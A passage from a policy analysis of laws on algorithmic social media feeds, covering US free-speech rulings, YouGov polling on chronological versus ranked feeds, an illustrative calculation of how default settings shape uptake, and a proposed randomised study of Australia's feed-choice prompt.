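| California and New York, minors | Enacted in 2024 | Not personalised |

Free-speech law limits what American states can do. California restricts algorithmic feeds for young users, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block those restrictions as a whole, though it blocked a separate rule about showing minors the number of likes on a post. The court thought that whether a personalised feed expresses anything would depend on facts about each platform. The statement by Change Research (2026), a polling firm, that federal judges have struck down laws restricting such feeds for young users is therefore too sweeping for California.

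In a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws limiting content moderation, the US Supreme Court majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. A platform that ranked for quality or bridging might therefore have stronger constitutional protection than one that only predicted clicks, because it would be making editorial judgements. A US law requiring platforms to promote particular news outlets, as Britain is considering, would probably be even harder to defend in court than a limit on data, because the government would be choosing whose speech to favour.

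### What people want and what they use

Laws that rely on choice assume that a fair number of people want a different feed. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. They may use social media more because they enjoy algorithmic feeds, or they may have grown used to what they see most. Either way, most users could prefer one kind of feed while the people who account for most of the hours spent on a platform prefer another.

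The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked about each system separately, and 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic ranking, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people may want a ranked feed at some times and a chronological one at others, which would be a reason to let users switch between them rather than ban ranking.

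Users' actual choices are harder to establish. Before the 2023 experiment on X, about three-quarters of participants were using the ranked feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap. They were active X users, not typical Americans, so the difference between this figure and the poll may not mean that people say one thing and do another. There seem to be no public figures on how many Europeans use the Article 38 options. People also won't look for a setting unless they know that the posts in their feed are selected for them, and Ofcom's 2022 work on plurality raised the concern that many don't fully understand this.

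A rough calculation shows how much the default could matter. It assumes 100 people who divide as in the recent YouGov poll, so 46 prefer a chronological feed, 26 prefer an algorithmic one and 28 choose neither. It also assumes that only one in ten people who prefer the feed that isn't their default ever switch, and that undecided people split evenly when a prompt makes them choose.

| Rule | People on the chronological feed |
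|---|---|
| Ranked feed by default, with a switch | 5 |
| Prompt that everyone must answer | 60 |
| Chronological feed by default, with a switch | 97 |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, and many people might switch away from a chronological default because they find it dull. But the same preferences can produce very different outcomes under different defaults, so the number of people who use a hidden option is weak evidence of how many want it.

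### Why the laws' effects are unknown

No published study appears to have measured the effect of any of these laws on media plurality or polarisation. The Amsterdam trial of a less personalised TikTok comes close to testing a European option, but it measured neither outcome. Comparing people who switch off profiling with people who don't would be misleading, because those who switch it off may already be more worried about privacy, more interested in news or more tired of arguments.

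Australia could do much better, because it will have to introduce its prompt to millions of existing users. Platforms could send it to a randomly chosen half of them a few months before the rest. To keep the groups alike, researchers would then compare everyone who received the prompt early with everyone still waiting, whatever feed each person chose.

Small changes in feelings are hard to detect with this method because many people would keep their old feed. If the prompt moved 30 people in every 100 to a chronological feed and reduced polarisation among them by 0.03 standard deviations, the difference between the groups would be only 0.009. Detecting that reliably would take about 190,000 survey responses in each group, compared with 17,000 if everyone in one group changed feeds. Plurality would be easier to study. Platforms already record which outlets appear in each feed, so they could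 compare the number of outlets, their political range and the share that goes to the largest few without a survey. A regulator would need to require those records before the prompts begin, because no one could reconstruct the comparison once everyone had been asked.
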